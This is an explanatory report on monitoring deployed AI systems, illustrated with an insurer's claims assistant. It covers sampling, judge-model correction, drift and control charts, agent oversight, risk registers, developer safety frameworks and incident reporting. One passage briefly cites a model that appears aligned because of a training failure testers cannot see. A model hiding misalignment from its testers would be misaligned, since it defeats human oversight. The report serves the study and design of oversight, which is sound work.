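If a proportion p of letters disclose personal details, the chance that one letter is fine is (1 − p), and the chance that all n letters in a sample are fine is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1% and a reviewer reads 500 letters, the chance of finding at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, so the reviewer will probably find none. At that rate, an insurer that sends 50,000 letters a year discloses personal details in about 50 of them.

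If a sample of n cases contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, as in tests before launch. This limit is the failure rate p at which a sample with no failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n.

| Letters reviewed | Chance of finding a 1-in-100 failure | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 failure | Upper limit if the reviewer finds none |
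|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

These figures are correct only if the reviewer catches every fault and the sample covers the whole period. If she catches only four in five faults, the 39% falls to 33%. If the sample is drawn in May, it cannot reveal a fault that began with an update in June.

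Software is better than reviewers at finding this particular failure because it can search every letter for policy numbers that don't belong to the recipient. Reviewers can then concentrate on mistakes that take judgment to recognise. The insurer can also target letters where a failure is more likely. If one in 50 letters to households with two policies mixes up the customers, reading 150 of those letters gives a 95% chance of catching the problem. A targeted sample can't give the overall failure rate, so the insurer also needs a random sample.

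### When the right answer comes late or never

A fraud team may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and a lender may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repays (Solozobov, 2026, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*). The insurer learns of wrong refusals from complaints, which also take months. It rarely learns of wrong payments this way, because customers rarely complain about receiving money they were not owed.

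When outcomes arrive late, recent months can look better than they are. By September, an insurer will have received most of the complaints about March's refusals but few of those about August's, so August will look better even if nothing has changed. The insurer should allow the same follow-up time for every month, for instance by counting complaints upheld within 120 days of each refusal. August's figure will then not be ready until the end of the year.

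Some outcomes never appear because the system's own output prevents them. Practitioners raised this problem in three of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the record can look the same as one for a false alarm. Nirujan and colleagues note that leaving some patients untreated for comparison may be unethical. A comparison is easier for the insurer, which can hide the recommendation from handlers for a small random share of claims, as in a trial before launch.

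Senior handlers can grade a sample from scratch, which avoids most of the delay but takes up their time. Another substitute is a record that somebody already creates for other reasons. Nirujan and colleagues describe a US registry for AI that reads medical images. The registry uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, compares them with the imaging system's output, and sends disagreements to people for review. Such substitutes have their own errors. If the radiologist saw the AI's output before writing the report, some of the agreement may reflect the AI's influence on her rather than its accuracy.

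### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

Handlers can grade a few hundred claims a week. A judge model, which is an AI model that grades the outputs of another AI system, can grade thousands overnight. It makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. If the insurer knows both, it can correct the judge's raw figure with a formula that dates from 1978 and was devised for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to the share of correct answers, and it works the same way for the share of faulty ones:

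true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 6% of recommended refusals as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96, the corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.76, or about 2.6%. Without the correction, the insurer would believe the rate had exceeded its 4% threshold and would suspend the assistant's refusals.

The correction is large because sound recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, about 263 are wrong, and the judge flags 210 of those. It also flags 4% of the 9,737 sound ones, or about 390, so nearly two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

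The 2.6% is also far less certain than one would expect from a sample of 10,000, because the insurer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have graded. If it used 100 wrong recommendations and 400 sound ones, the 95% interval by Lee and colleagues' method would run from 0% to about 5%. If the handlers had instead graded 500 random recommendations without the judge and found 13 wrong (also 2.6%), the same number of human grades would have given a narrower interval, from 1.5% to 4.4%.

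When failures are rare, using an AI judge and correcting for its errors can give a less precise estimate of the failure rate than using the same human effort to grade outputs directly. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected judge is more precise. By that condition, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both sound and faulty outputs is more precise only if the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. They also tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None beat human grading alone, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

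The comparison favours the judge more if the insurer can reuse one set of human grades for many weeks. That works only while the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rate. Suppose the supplier's new version writes differently and the judge's specificity on it falls from 0.96 to 0.94. With the true error rate still at 2.6%, the judge now flags 7.9% of recommendations. The old correction converts this to an estimated error rate of 5.2%, so the insurer would think errors had doubled when the rate had not changed.

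*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a failure in real data. Fiedler used judge models to compare two models' answers to exam questions. For one judge grading biology answers, the denominator of the formula (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. A denominator of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing, and a value near 0 magnifies every error in the estimate. When Fiedler applied one model's calibration to both models in the harder of his two subjects, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

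Fiedler recommends checking the denominator separately for each model before relying on a correction. Nirujan and colleagues warn that the judge's supplier may update it, and that even reordering the examples in its instructions can alter its verdicts. The insurer should therefore record the judge's version and test the judge again after any change to it or to the model it assesses.

When failures are rare, a judge is more useful for finding them than for estimating how often they occur. In the example above, a handler who reads only flagged recommendations finds that about one in three is wrong, compared with one in 38 in a random sample. The insurer can study those errors to understand what is going wrong, but should still use the random sample to estimate the rate.

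### Measuring drift

Drift measures don't need the right answers. The population stability index, widely used in credit scoring, compares the current mix of cases with a baseline. For each group, e is the expected share from the baseline and a is the actual share now:

index = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

The table applies it to an invented change in the insurer's claims, and adds error rates that the index does not use.

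| Type of claim | Baseline share | Share now | Contribution to the index | Error rate at baseline | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 1% | 1% |
| Fire | 30% | 30% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Storm | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 6% | 10% |
| All claims | 100% | 100% | 0.063 | 2.3% | 4.0% |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The insurer's index is 0.063, so the insurer would do nothing, although its error rate has risen from 2.3% to 4.0%. The change in the mix of claims alone would have raised the error rate to 2.8%. The rest of the increase comes from the assistant doing worse on storm claims, which does not affect the index. The assistant may be doing worse because the insurer rewrote its storm cover.

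The usual limits are also the same for every sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that the right cut-off depends on the number of cases and groups. By their approximation, comparing two samples of 100 claims each, sorted into ten groups, gives an average index of about 0.18 even if nothing has changed. With 2,000 claims in each sample and three groups, an index above 0.006 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the 0.063 in the table is clear evidence of a change.

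A real change in the data may not matter in practice. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the changes was of practical importance. A drift alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to grade more cases. If the insurer sees more storm claims, it can grade an extra hundred of them to find out whether the assistant handles them well.

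### Monitoring without outcomes

Outcomes arrive late in lending and fraud detection, so researchers have looked for ways to detect a failing model without them. These label-free methods track the model's inputs, scores and apparent confidence. Some also compare several models and treat growing disagreement as a warning.

Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested four such measures on 1.37 million loans that the US company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. He used the 2008 loans to train a simple model to predict default, then applied it unchanged to each later year's loans. Two measures were stability indices, one for the loans' features and one for the model's scores, each with an alarm threshold of 0.25. The other two tracked how uncertain the model's predictions were and how far the distribution of its confidence had moved.

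He then damaged copies of the data in known ways. In one version he added noise to borrowers' incomes and two other features. In another he added the same noise and reversed some outcomes, so that a repaid loan counted as a default or vice versa. In a third he only reversed outcomes, starting with 3% of loans in 2009 and reaching 25% from 2013.

Reversing only the outcomes necessarily left all four measures unchanged in every year, because the measures don't use outcomes. If the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same, no measure based on inputs and model outputs can detect it. The insurer would have this problem if it narrowed its storm cover and kept receiving the same kinds of claim.

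On the undamaged data, two of the four alarms were already on in 2009, and all four were on from 2012 until the end. The loans really had changed, and the yearly default rate had risen from 13% to as much as 27%. But a lender cannot use alarms that have all been on for seven years to notice a new problem. In those years, the added noise did not change the combined alarm level.

The underlying numbers still responded to the noise. The index for the loans' features was up to 1.84 higher than with the undamaged data, but a lender would have no undamaged copy and would have to judge from the trend. The confidence measures were less reliable. In 2013 both were already above their alarm levels, and the noise lowered them slightly, so the damaged data looked a little healthier than the undamaged data.

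The test is harsher than normal practice, because few lenders would leave a model unchanged for a decade. The damage was artificial, and the four measures covered only three of the seven kinds that Solozobov describes. He reports the alarms for each year but not the model's accuracy, so readers can't tell how many of the alarms were justified. The blind spot alone is enough to support his advice to keep checking a sample against real outcomes. The insurer can use label-free measures to help decide when to grade more claims, but not to replace grading.

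### Setting the alarm

Even with perfect grading, a weekly figure varies by chance. A control chart, which factories have used for about a century, plots the indicator over time against its usual level and a limit, customarily three standard deviations above that level. For a rate p in samples of n cases, one standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 2% of recommended refusals are normally wrong and the insurer grades 200 a week, one standard deviation is about one percentage point, so the limit is 5%, or 10 wrong refusals.

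A lower limit catches a real rise sooner but causes more false alarms.

| Alarm when the wrong refusals in 200 reach | False alarms if the true rate stays at 2% | Average wait if it rises to 3% | Average wait if it rises to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One every 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 8 | One every 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10 | One every 134 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |

The 4% threshold the insurer chose earlier corresponds to the middle row, where the head of claims would suspend an assistant that is working normally two or three times a year. Moving to 10 would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but a rise to 3% would then go unnoticed for about three months on average.

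Which row is best depends on the consequences of each mistake. A false alarm every five weeks is tolerable if it only means that someone reads twenty more files, but not if it stops a service that thousands of people rely on.

The insurer can do better by immediately grading another 200 refusals whenever it finds 8 or more wrong ones, and suspending the assistant's refusals only if the second sample also contains 8 or more. A false suspension would then happen about once in eight years, and a rise in the error rate to 4% would lead to suspension after a little over three weeks on average. Larger samples would also help. With 800 refusals graded a week and an alarm at 28 wrong ones, false alarms would happen about once in five years, and a rise to 4% would usually trigger the alarm in the first or second week.

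The chart can also reveal a pattern that no single week does. Four weeks in a row with 7 wrong refusals each would not trigger an alarm set at 8. But if the true rate were still 2%, four straight weeks with 7 or more would occur only about one time in 7,000. Some control charts detect such runs by adding up small excesses from week to week.

More indicators produce more false alarms. If the insurer tracks ten independent indicators and each gives a false alarm one week in 20, there will be at least one false alarm in 40% of weeks. Nirujan and colleagues call the result alert fatigue, in which staff learn to ignore the alerts or switch the monitoring off. It is better to let only a few indicators stop the system and to review the others once a month.

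Leest and colleagues write that practitioners usually trace the cause of a genuine alarm by hand, matching error messages from different systems and contacting the teams that supply the data. At the insurer, the analyst would start with the wrong refusals and check whether they share a model version, a retrieved document or a type of claim.

### What changes with agents

If the insurer turns the assistant into an agent that looks up policies, writes to customers and pays claims, it should grade the whole run, from the first instruction to the last action, rather than only the final result. An agent can pay the right amount to the right person after opening three other customers' files. Naveed and colleagues list other problems that a good final answer can hide, including needless loops, invalid requests to other software and tasks that the agent only partly completed.

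Long runs also give small errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a run of 20 steps is free of mistakes only 82% of the time. Many of those mistakes will be harmless, because the agent notices and corrects them. The insurer should keep separate counts of the runs that ended badly, the runs that broke a rule and the runs that only wasted effort. If it added them together, a rise in wrongful payments would be hard to notice among the repeated searches.

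The insurer can use ordinary software to check fixed rules in every run, for example that no payment exceeded the limit and that the agent opened only the claimant's file. A person or a judge model has to assess whether the agent was right to accept a customer's explanation, so the insurer has to rely on a sample. It should sample whole runs, because a reviewer who sees a single step often cannot tell whether it was reasonable. Long runs take far longer to grade than a single recommendation, and participants in NIST's workshops said that lengthy agent tasks particularly strain resources. With the same staff, the insurer will grade fewer runs than it would single recommendations, and will be less likely to find rare failures.

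There is little independent evidence on how well agent monitoring works. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, everything on how agents carry out tasks came from outside the academic literature. They say that such material and vendors' claims dominate the evidence on generative AI in general.

### What teams monitor in practice

The limited evidence on everyday practice suggests that teams measure a model's inputs and outputs more than its consequences. Leest and colleagues held seven sessions with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial and industrial technology, and e-commerce. In six sessions, practitioners said their teams recorded statistics on the model's predictions. In four, they said they tracked what happened afterwards, such as whether customers bought something. Those teams still struggled to link a change in results to a change in the model, because so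 much else was changing. Seven sessions with volunteers can't show how common these practices are, but people who volunteer to discuss monitoring probably do more of it than most.

Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or custom-built ones. Because the figure includes teams that built their own tools, it is not the share without monitoring. Those teams may monitor more carefully than a team that bought a product and never looks at it.

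Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 53,925 open-source code repositories in which tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for monitoring drift. The figure of 53,925 is only the number of projects listed as depending on one of eight tools. The original study, *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026), excluded tutorials, projects with few followers and projects not written in Python, which left 1,557, and found the tools in actual use in 969 of them.

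| Tool | Main purpose | Projects using it |
|---|---|---|
| Wandb | Tracking experiments | 447 |
| MLflow | Tracking experiments and managing models | 400 |
| Evidently AI | Checking data and models, including for drift | 23 |
| Deepchecks | Checking data and models | 5 |

The two tools for checking data and models appeared in fewer than 3% of the 969 projects. Wandb has a monitoring feature that 406 projects used, but Zampetti and colleagues explain that it mainly tracks models during training rather than in live use. Counting it would greatly overstate how many projects monitor live systems.

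The study's low figure is good evidence that developers who publish their code rarely include drift checks, but weak evidence about what deployers such as banks, hospitals or insurers do. Many open-source projects never serve real users and so have nothing to monitor, and companies keep most of their production code private. A project could also monitor its model with a tool other than the eight tools in the study.

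The research literature has a similar gap. In their review, Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring method or tool in 78 sources. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation of it, 24 had tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine had evaluated it in live production. Operational performance, such as speed and errors, was among the most frequently monitored properties. Changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers were the least monitored, covered by two of 94 sources, even though label-free methods cannot detect this kind of drift when it occurs on its own. No source covered a whole system from incoming data to effects on the business. The review counts what sources describe, so it doesn't measure how often organisations monitor these properties or evaluate their tools, but a buyer of a monitoring tool should ask for evidence from live use.

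NIST's workshops and literature review produced a list of what makes it hard to monitor functionality, meaning whether a system still works as intended. Rao and colleagues name two gaps that need more attention, which are systematic ways to compare models and the setting of baselines and thresholds. They add three known barriers:

- Teams find it difficult to detect declining performance and drift.
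- Good ground truth is often missing, late or expensive.
- Tracking performance over a long period takes extra logging and patience.

Better software can help compare models and detect drift. People still have to decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable, which the insurer can do in a meeting. For many systems, someone who knows the work also has to establish the right answers. At the insurer, this takes senior handlers' time every week for as long as the assistant is in use.

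## Following an identified risk from the register to a decision

Someone has to connect each figure that monitoring produces to a particular risk and decide what to do when the figure gets worse. The risk register is the natural place to do this. Suppose the insurer's register has this entry for the claims assistant: "The model may be biased. Likelihood medium, impact high. Owner: AI committee. Status: open. Treatment: monitor."

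The entry has no description of what the bias consists of or whom it affects, so nobody could take even a first measurement. The entry could stay the same for three years while the bias trebled or disappeared, yet it looks complete because it has an owner, a status and a planned treatment.

### What a trackable entry contains

| Field | Vague entry | Trackable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Specific failure | The model may be biased | The assistant wrongly recommends refusing valid claims from poorer districts more often than those from other districts |
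| People affected | – | Customers in the poorest quarter of districts, who make about 800 valid claims a month |
| Owner | AI committee | Head of claims |
| Indicator | – | Wrong-refusal rate in poorer districts minus the rate elsewhere, from 500 valid claims in each group every month |
| Threshold | – | At 1 percentage point, read the files and look for a cause; at 2 points, suspend refusal recommendations for the affected claims |
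| Last measured value | Medium, undated | 0.2 points on 30 April |
| Action due | Monitor | Next reading by 31 May; any suspension within five working days of the reading |
| Condition for closing | – | Over three months, the whole 95% interval for the gap lies below 2 points, and the insurer has reviewed every affected claim |

The risk has a single owner because a committee that meets every quarter cannot suspend the recommendations between meetings. The owner also needs permission to switch them off. Without it, she can only report that the threshold has been crossed.

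There are two thresholds because one action is much more burdensome than the other. If both groups had a true error rate of 2%, a gap of at least 1 percentage point would appear by chance about one month in six, and a gap of 2 points about once in five years.

The insurer should write the closing condition before the first reading, for the same reason it sets a pass mark before a test. Otherwise the owner may close the entry after one good month, or leave it open so long that nobody reads it.

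The vague entry also hid several different risks. The assistant might treat tenants, older customers or people writing in a second language worse than other customers, and each of these risks needs its own entry. The insurer probably can't measure all of them every month, but it can choose one or two and record that it isn't measuring the others.

### Three months of readings

| Month | Wrong refusals in 500 valid claims, poorer districts | Wrong refusals in 500 valid claims, elsewhere | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval for the gap |
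|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11 | 10 | 0.2 | −1.6 to 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 10 | 1.8 | −0.3 to 3.9 |
| June | 24 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.8 to 5.2 |

No action is needed in April. In May the gap passes the first threshold, so the head of claims has someone read the 19 wrong refusals from poorer districts. Nine of them involve handwritten repair estimates, which small local builders often supply, and all nine date from after 15 May, when the supplier's release 4.3 went live. She asks the supplier whether the release changed how the assistant reads scanned documents, and gets no answer. The interval for May still includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance, and she does not act on the nine files, though a bolder owner might have.

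In June the gap passes the second threshold. Of the 24 wrong refusals in poorer districts, 15 involve handwritten estimates. That leaves nine, the same number as in the other districts. The head of claims suspends refusal recommendations for every claim with a handwritten estimate, and handlers judge those claims from the file. Suspending recommendations only in poorer districts would leave customers elsewhere exposed to the same fault.

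She also has an analyst search the log for similar claims that the insurer has refused since 15 May, so that senior handlers can review them. The assistant still produces recommendations for handwritten claims, but the software hides them from handlers. This lets the insurer keep measuring the gap and check whether the supplier's next release closes it.

With the vague entry, the register would have read "medium, high, open" in all three months.

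### What is wrong with likelihood and severity scores

Ratings such as "medium" and "high" come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Assessors pick a level on each scale, often from 1 to 5, and the cell where the two levels meet gives the risk's priority. Many organisations multiply the two levels to get a score.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that these grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The invented example below shows how, using scales on which each level covers a tenfold range.

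| | Valid claims refused | Letters disclosing another customer's details |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 90 | 110 |
| Likelihood level | 3 (10 to 100) | 4 (100 to 1,000) |
| Average loss per event | $9,000 | $1,100 |
| Severity level | 3 ($1,000 to $10,000) | 3 ($1,000 to $10,000) |
| Score | 9 | 12 |
| Expected loss a year | $810,000 | $121,000 |

The letters score higher than the refused claims, although their expected loss is about a seventh as large. The levels are only ranks, so multiplying them does not measure any quantity.

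Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings because the categories require so much judgment.

The width of the levels is the biggest problem for tracking. Wrongful refusals could rise from 11 to 95 a year and the likelihood level would stay at 3, but a rise from 99 to 101 would move it to 4.

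Better matrix design helps only up to a point. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix agrees with the underlying quantities only if its designer follows certain rules. One rule is that no cell in the lowest likelihood column can be in the top category, usually coloured red. This follows from the modest requirement that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The lowest likelihood column includes risks with a probability close to zero, whose expected loss is also close to zero however severe the event. An organisation that wants a rare disaster to stand out therefore has to track it in some other way.

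Cox advised using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them. A team can still use a matrix to sort forty risks in an afternoon and decide which ones need an indicator.

### Ranges instead of scores

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing levels with quantitative ranges and probability distributions, and for carrying the uncertainty through every step of the calculation.

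The insurer can take some ranges directly from its monitoring. June's gap of 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points, applied to 800 valid claims a month, means roughly 6 to 42 additional wrong recommendations a month in poorer districts. If a reviewer reads 1,000 letters and finds no disclosures, the upper limit on the disclosure rate is 0.3%, so 50,000 letters a year would contain between 0 and 150 disclosures.

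If each disclosure costs between $100 and $5,000, the yearly loss could be anything from nothing to $750,000. The top figure is pessimistic because it combines the worst frequency with the worst cost. A simulation that repeatedly draws a value from each range would show how likely such a loss is. But the insurer can already see from the simple calculation that it knows too little about this risk, and that reading more letters would narrow the range.

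An organisation can learn from a range that turns out to be wrong. If the range in the register is 6 to 42 and an audit finds 90, the insurer knows that its estimate was bad. The same audit would not have shown a rating of "medium" to be wrong. One objection to ranges is that they make guesses look scientific, and people also tend to make them too narrow.

In their guidance for general-purpose AI, Barrett and colleagues suggest rating impacts on a scale first, then considering a quantitative assessment, for instance of possible deaths. This can show that one scenario is orders of magnitude worse than another with a similar rating. For likelihood, they recommend drawing on public databases of AI incidents.

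### Risks that nobody can measure yet

Some risks have no indicator and too little history to estimate a range, but they still belong in the register, described in words. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a model that appears well aligned because its training failed in a way testers cannot see. In January 2025 they judged that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings were not yet good enough to assess this risk, and told developers to put it in the register anyway.

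A scenario can replace the indicator. For example, the insurer might write: "After two years of following the assistant, newer handlers can no longer judge a storm claim alone. The assistant fails during a week of storms, and they decide thousands of claims badly."

The entry then needs events that trigger a review. Barrett and colleagues suggest several kinds under Measure 3.1, including a safeguard that does not work as expected, a near miss in a critical process, and AI capabilities that arrive earlier than planned. For the insurer's scenario, the events could be an outage of more than a day, or the point when half the handlers are people who joined after the assistant's launch. The entry also needs an owner and a review date in case none of these events happens.

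A scenario entry can become as vague as "the model may be biased" if nobody would notice the events it describes. It also helps to consider what a first measurement would require. Here, the insurer could have twenty newer handlers judge closed storm claims without the assistant for a day and compare their decisions with those of senior handlers. If the newer handlers do badly, that result would be the first evidence for the risk in the entry.

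### Federal risk assessments without likelihoods

The best evidence that organisations list AI risks without estimating how large they are comes from critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and transport. An October 2023 executive order required the federal agencies responsible for these sectors to assess AI risks in each one. GAO checked whether all 17 assessments, from nine agencies, covered six basic activities.

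| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 |
| Identify risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 | 17 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | 17 |

Only one of the 17 assessments gave the likelihood of any risk, and none combined likelihood and magnitude into a level of risk, yet 16 listed remedies. A reader could learn from them that testing and backup systems are good ideas, but not which risk to spend money on first.

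The agencies had some good excuses. They had 90 days, the technology was changing quickly, and there was little historical data. Most also followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security that did not include likelihood. These were first attempts at assessing whole sectors, so they are weak evidence about the register of a single bank or hospital. But they show that agencies can complete a risk assessment as instructed without producing anything that a later assessment could be compared with.

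The Department of Homeland Security agreed to fix the guidance and originally expected to finish by 31 March 2025. As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. The department attributed the delay to a wider federal review of infrastructure policy.

### Scoring AI developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

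The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, depending on how fully the document addressed it. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed it.

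The median overall score was 18%. For risk governance the median was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic.

| What the framework should describe | How the 12 developers scored | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A management committee for risk | 9 scored 0% | G42, 90% |
| Internal audit of risk management | 7 scored 0% | Microsoft, 50% |
| How often to evaluate models | 7 scored 10% or less | Anthropic, 100% |
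| A system for tracking risks | 5 scored 50% or more | OpenAI and NVIDIA, 75% |
| How to decide whether to proceed | 10 scored 50% or more | Six developers, 75% |

Most frameworks therefore describe how the company will decide whether to go ahead with a model, but few commit it to a schedule of measurements to inform that decision. Numerical thresholds are also rare. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds on their risk indicators, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The scores for tracking are higher, but they are generous. OpenAI earned much of its 75% for describing its investment in precise evaluations, which are only one part of tracking a risk.

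The study scores only published documents, so a company with good internal controls but a short framework scores badly, while one that breaks detailed promises can score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and give the example of xAI releasing its Grok 4 model without the evaluation report that its framework had promised. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third overall and has by far the highest score for a risk committee. The criteria are deliberately demanding, so a score of 20% means a company is far below the practice of older high-risk industries, not that it does a fifth of what it should.

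Google DeepMind objected to an earlier round of SaferAI's scoring and a separate study, with a spokesperson telling TIME in July 2025 that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". That is true of any method that assesses only frameworks, but frameworks are the only commitments of this kind that outsiders can hold a company to.

Some developers also changed their thresholds. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the limits for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted these limits. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as accelerating AI research to, for example, twice its historical rate. It later removed the number. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons for such changes, but that outsiders can't tell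 without an explanation. When the insurer sets a new threshold, it should keep the old one in the register, with the date and reason for the change.

Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy that earned it the top score with one that requires more regular risk assessment but less action if an assessment is bad. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic justified this change by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The new version requires recurring risk reports with provision for external review, and Anthropic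 expects to publish one every three to six months.

Newer grades suggest that the general picture had changed little by mid-2026. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, expert reviewers graded nine developers on their frameworks, from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not published one. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the grades are only partly independent of the earlier scores. The reviewers found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative and that independent oversight was weak. At OpenAI, company leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a model's release without senior executives' agreement.

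## Recording incidents and near misses

Indicators cover only the failures that someone anticipated. Handlers or customers discover others, and the organisation can learn from these only if it records them.

### From a failure to a record

Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a valid storm claim. Several things have to happen before the insurer can learn from it:

1. The failure occurs.
2. Someone notices. A handler may reject the recommendation (a near miss), or the customer may complain after the refusal (an incident).
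3. That person connects the failure with AI. The customer has only a letter from the insurer and may not know that the assistant exists.
4. They report it. A handler who has just corrected the mistake may see no reason to spend ten minutes on a form.
5. The form has a place for it. If the only causes on the list are "wrong decision" and "late payment", the assistant's part in the failure disappears.
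6. Someone looks for patterns. Forty reports that go to forty team leaders look like forty unrelated mistakes.

The number of records, including near misses, is roughly a product:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × chance noticed × chance reported × chance labelled as AI

Each chance applies to the failures that got past the previous step. The last is the chance that the reporter knows AI was involved and has a form that lets them record it. If any factor is close to zero, the result is too, however large the others are. The numbers below are invented.

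| | No question about AI on the form | Same form, error rate doubles | Form asks about AI, original error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims assessed in a year | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 800 (2%) | 1,600 (4%) | 800 (2%) |
| Noticed (50%) | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Reported (10%) | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Labelled as AI | 0.4 (1%) | 0.8 (1%) | 20 (50%) |

With the old form, the insurer will record no AI incidents in about two years out of three. If the error rate doubles, the most likely count is still zero. When the insurer adds a question about AI, the count jumps to about 20, although the assistant is no worse. Managers who look only at the count will probably miss the rise in errors and worry when the form changes.

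A 10% chance of reporting may be too high an estimate. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that more than 95% of the harmful events documented in medical records never reach hospitals' official records, though this covers all kinds of medical harm, most of it unrelated to AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons why staff don't report problems with medical devices: they don't realise the device was involved, they don't know how to report, or nobody around them reports anything. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that people may also hide their unauthorised use of AI at work, so databases could contain few reports of it even if it happens often.

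The insurer also needs to count near misses separately from incidents. Suppose handlers catch 360 of the 800 wrong recommendations, and customer complaints reveal another 40. The other 400 customers lose money and nobody finds out. If handlers then become less careful and catch only 180, the number of customers with a wrongly refused claim rises from 440 to 620. But if customers complain at the same rate as before, a combined count of near misses and known incidents falls from 400 to about 236, which looks like a large improvement.

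*From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, proposes that a report include the product and version, the input and output, what the user did next, how severe the result was and, where possible, the number of uses needed to calculate an incident rate. A handler won't know most of this, but if she enters the run number, the insurer can fill in much of it from the log. The question about AI should also allow "don't know", because a high share of such answers shows that staff can't tell when AI was involved.

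### Chatbots in the US veterans' health service

The health service run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a heavily used system for reporting errors, but the system had no category for AI. The department's internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, first raised the problem in January 2026. Its short memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The watchdog gave its full account in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

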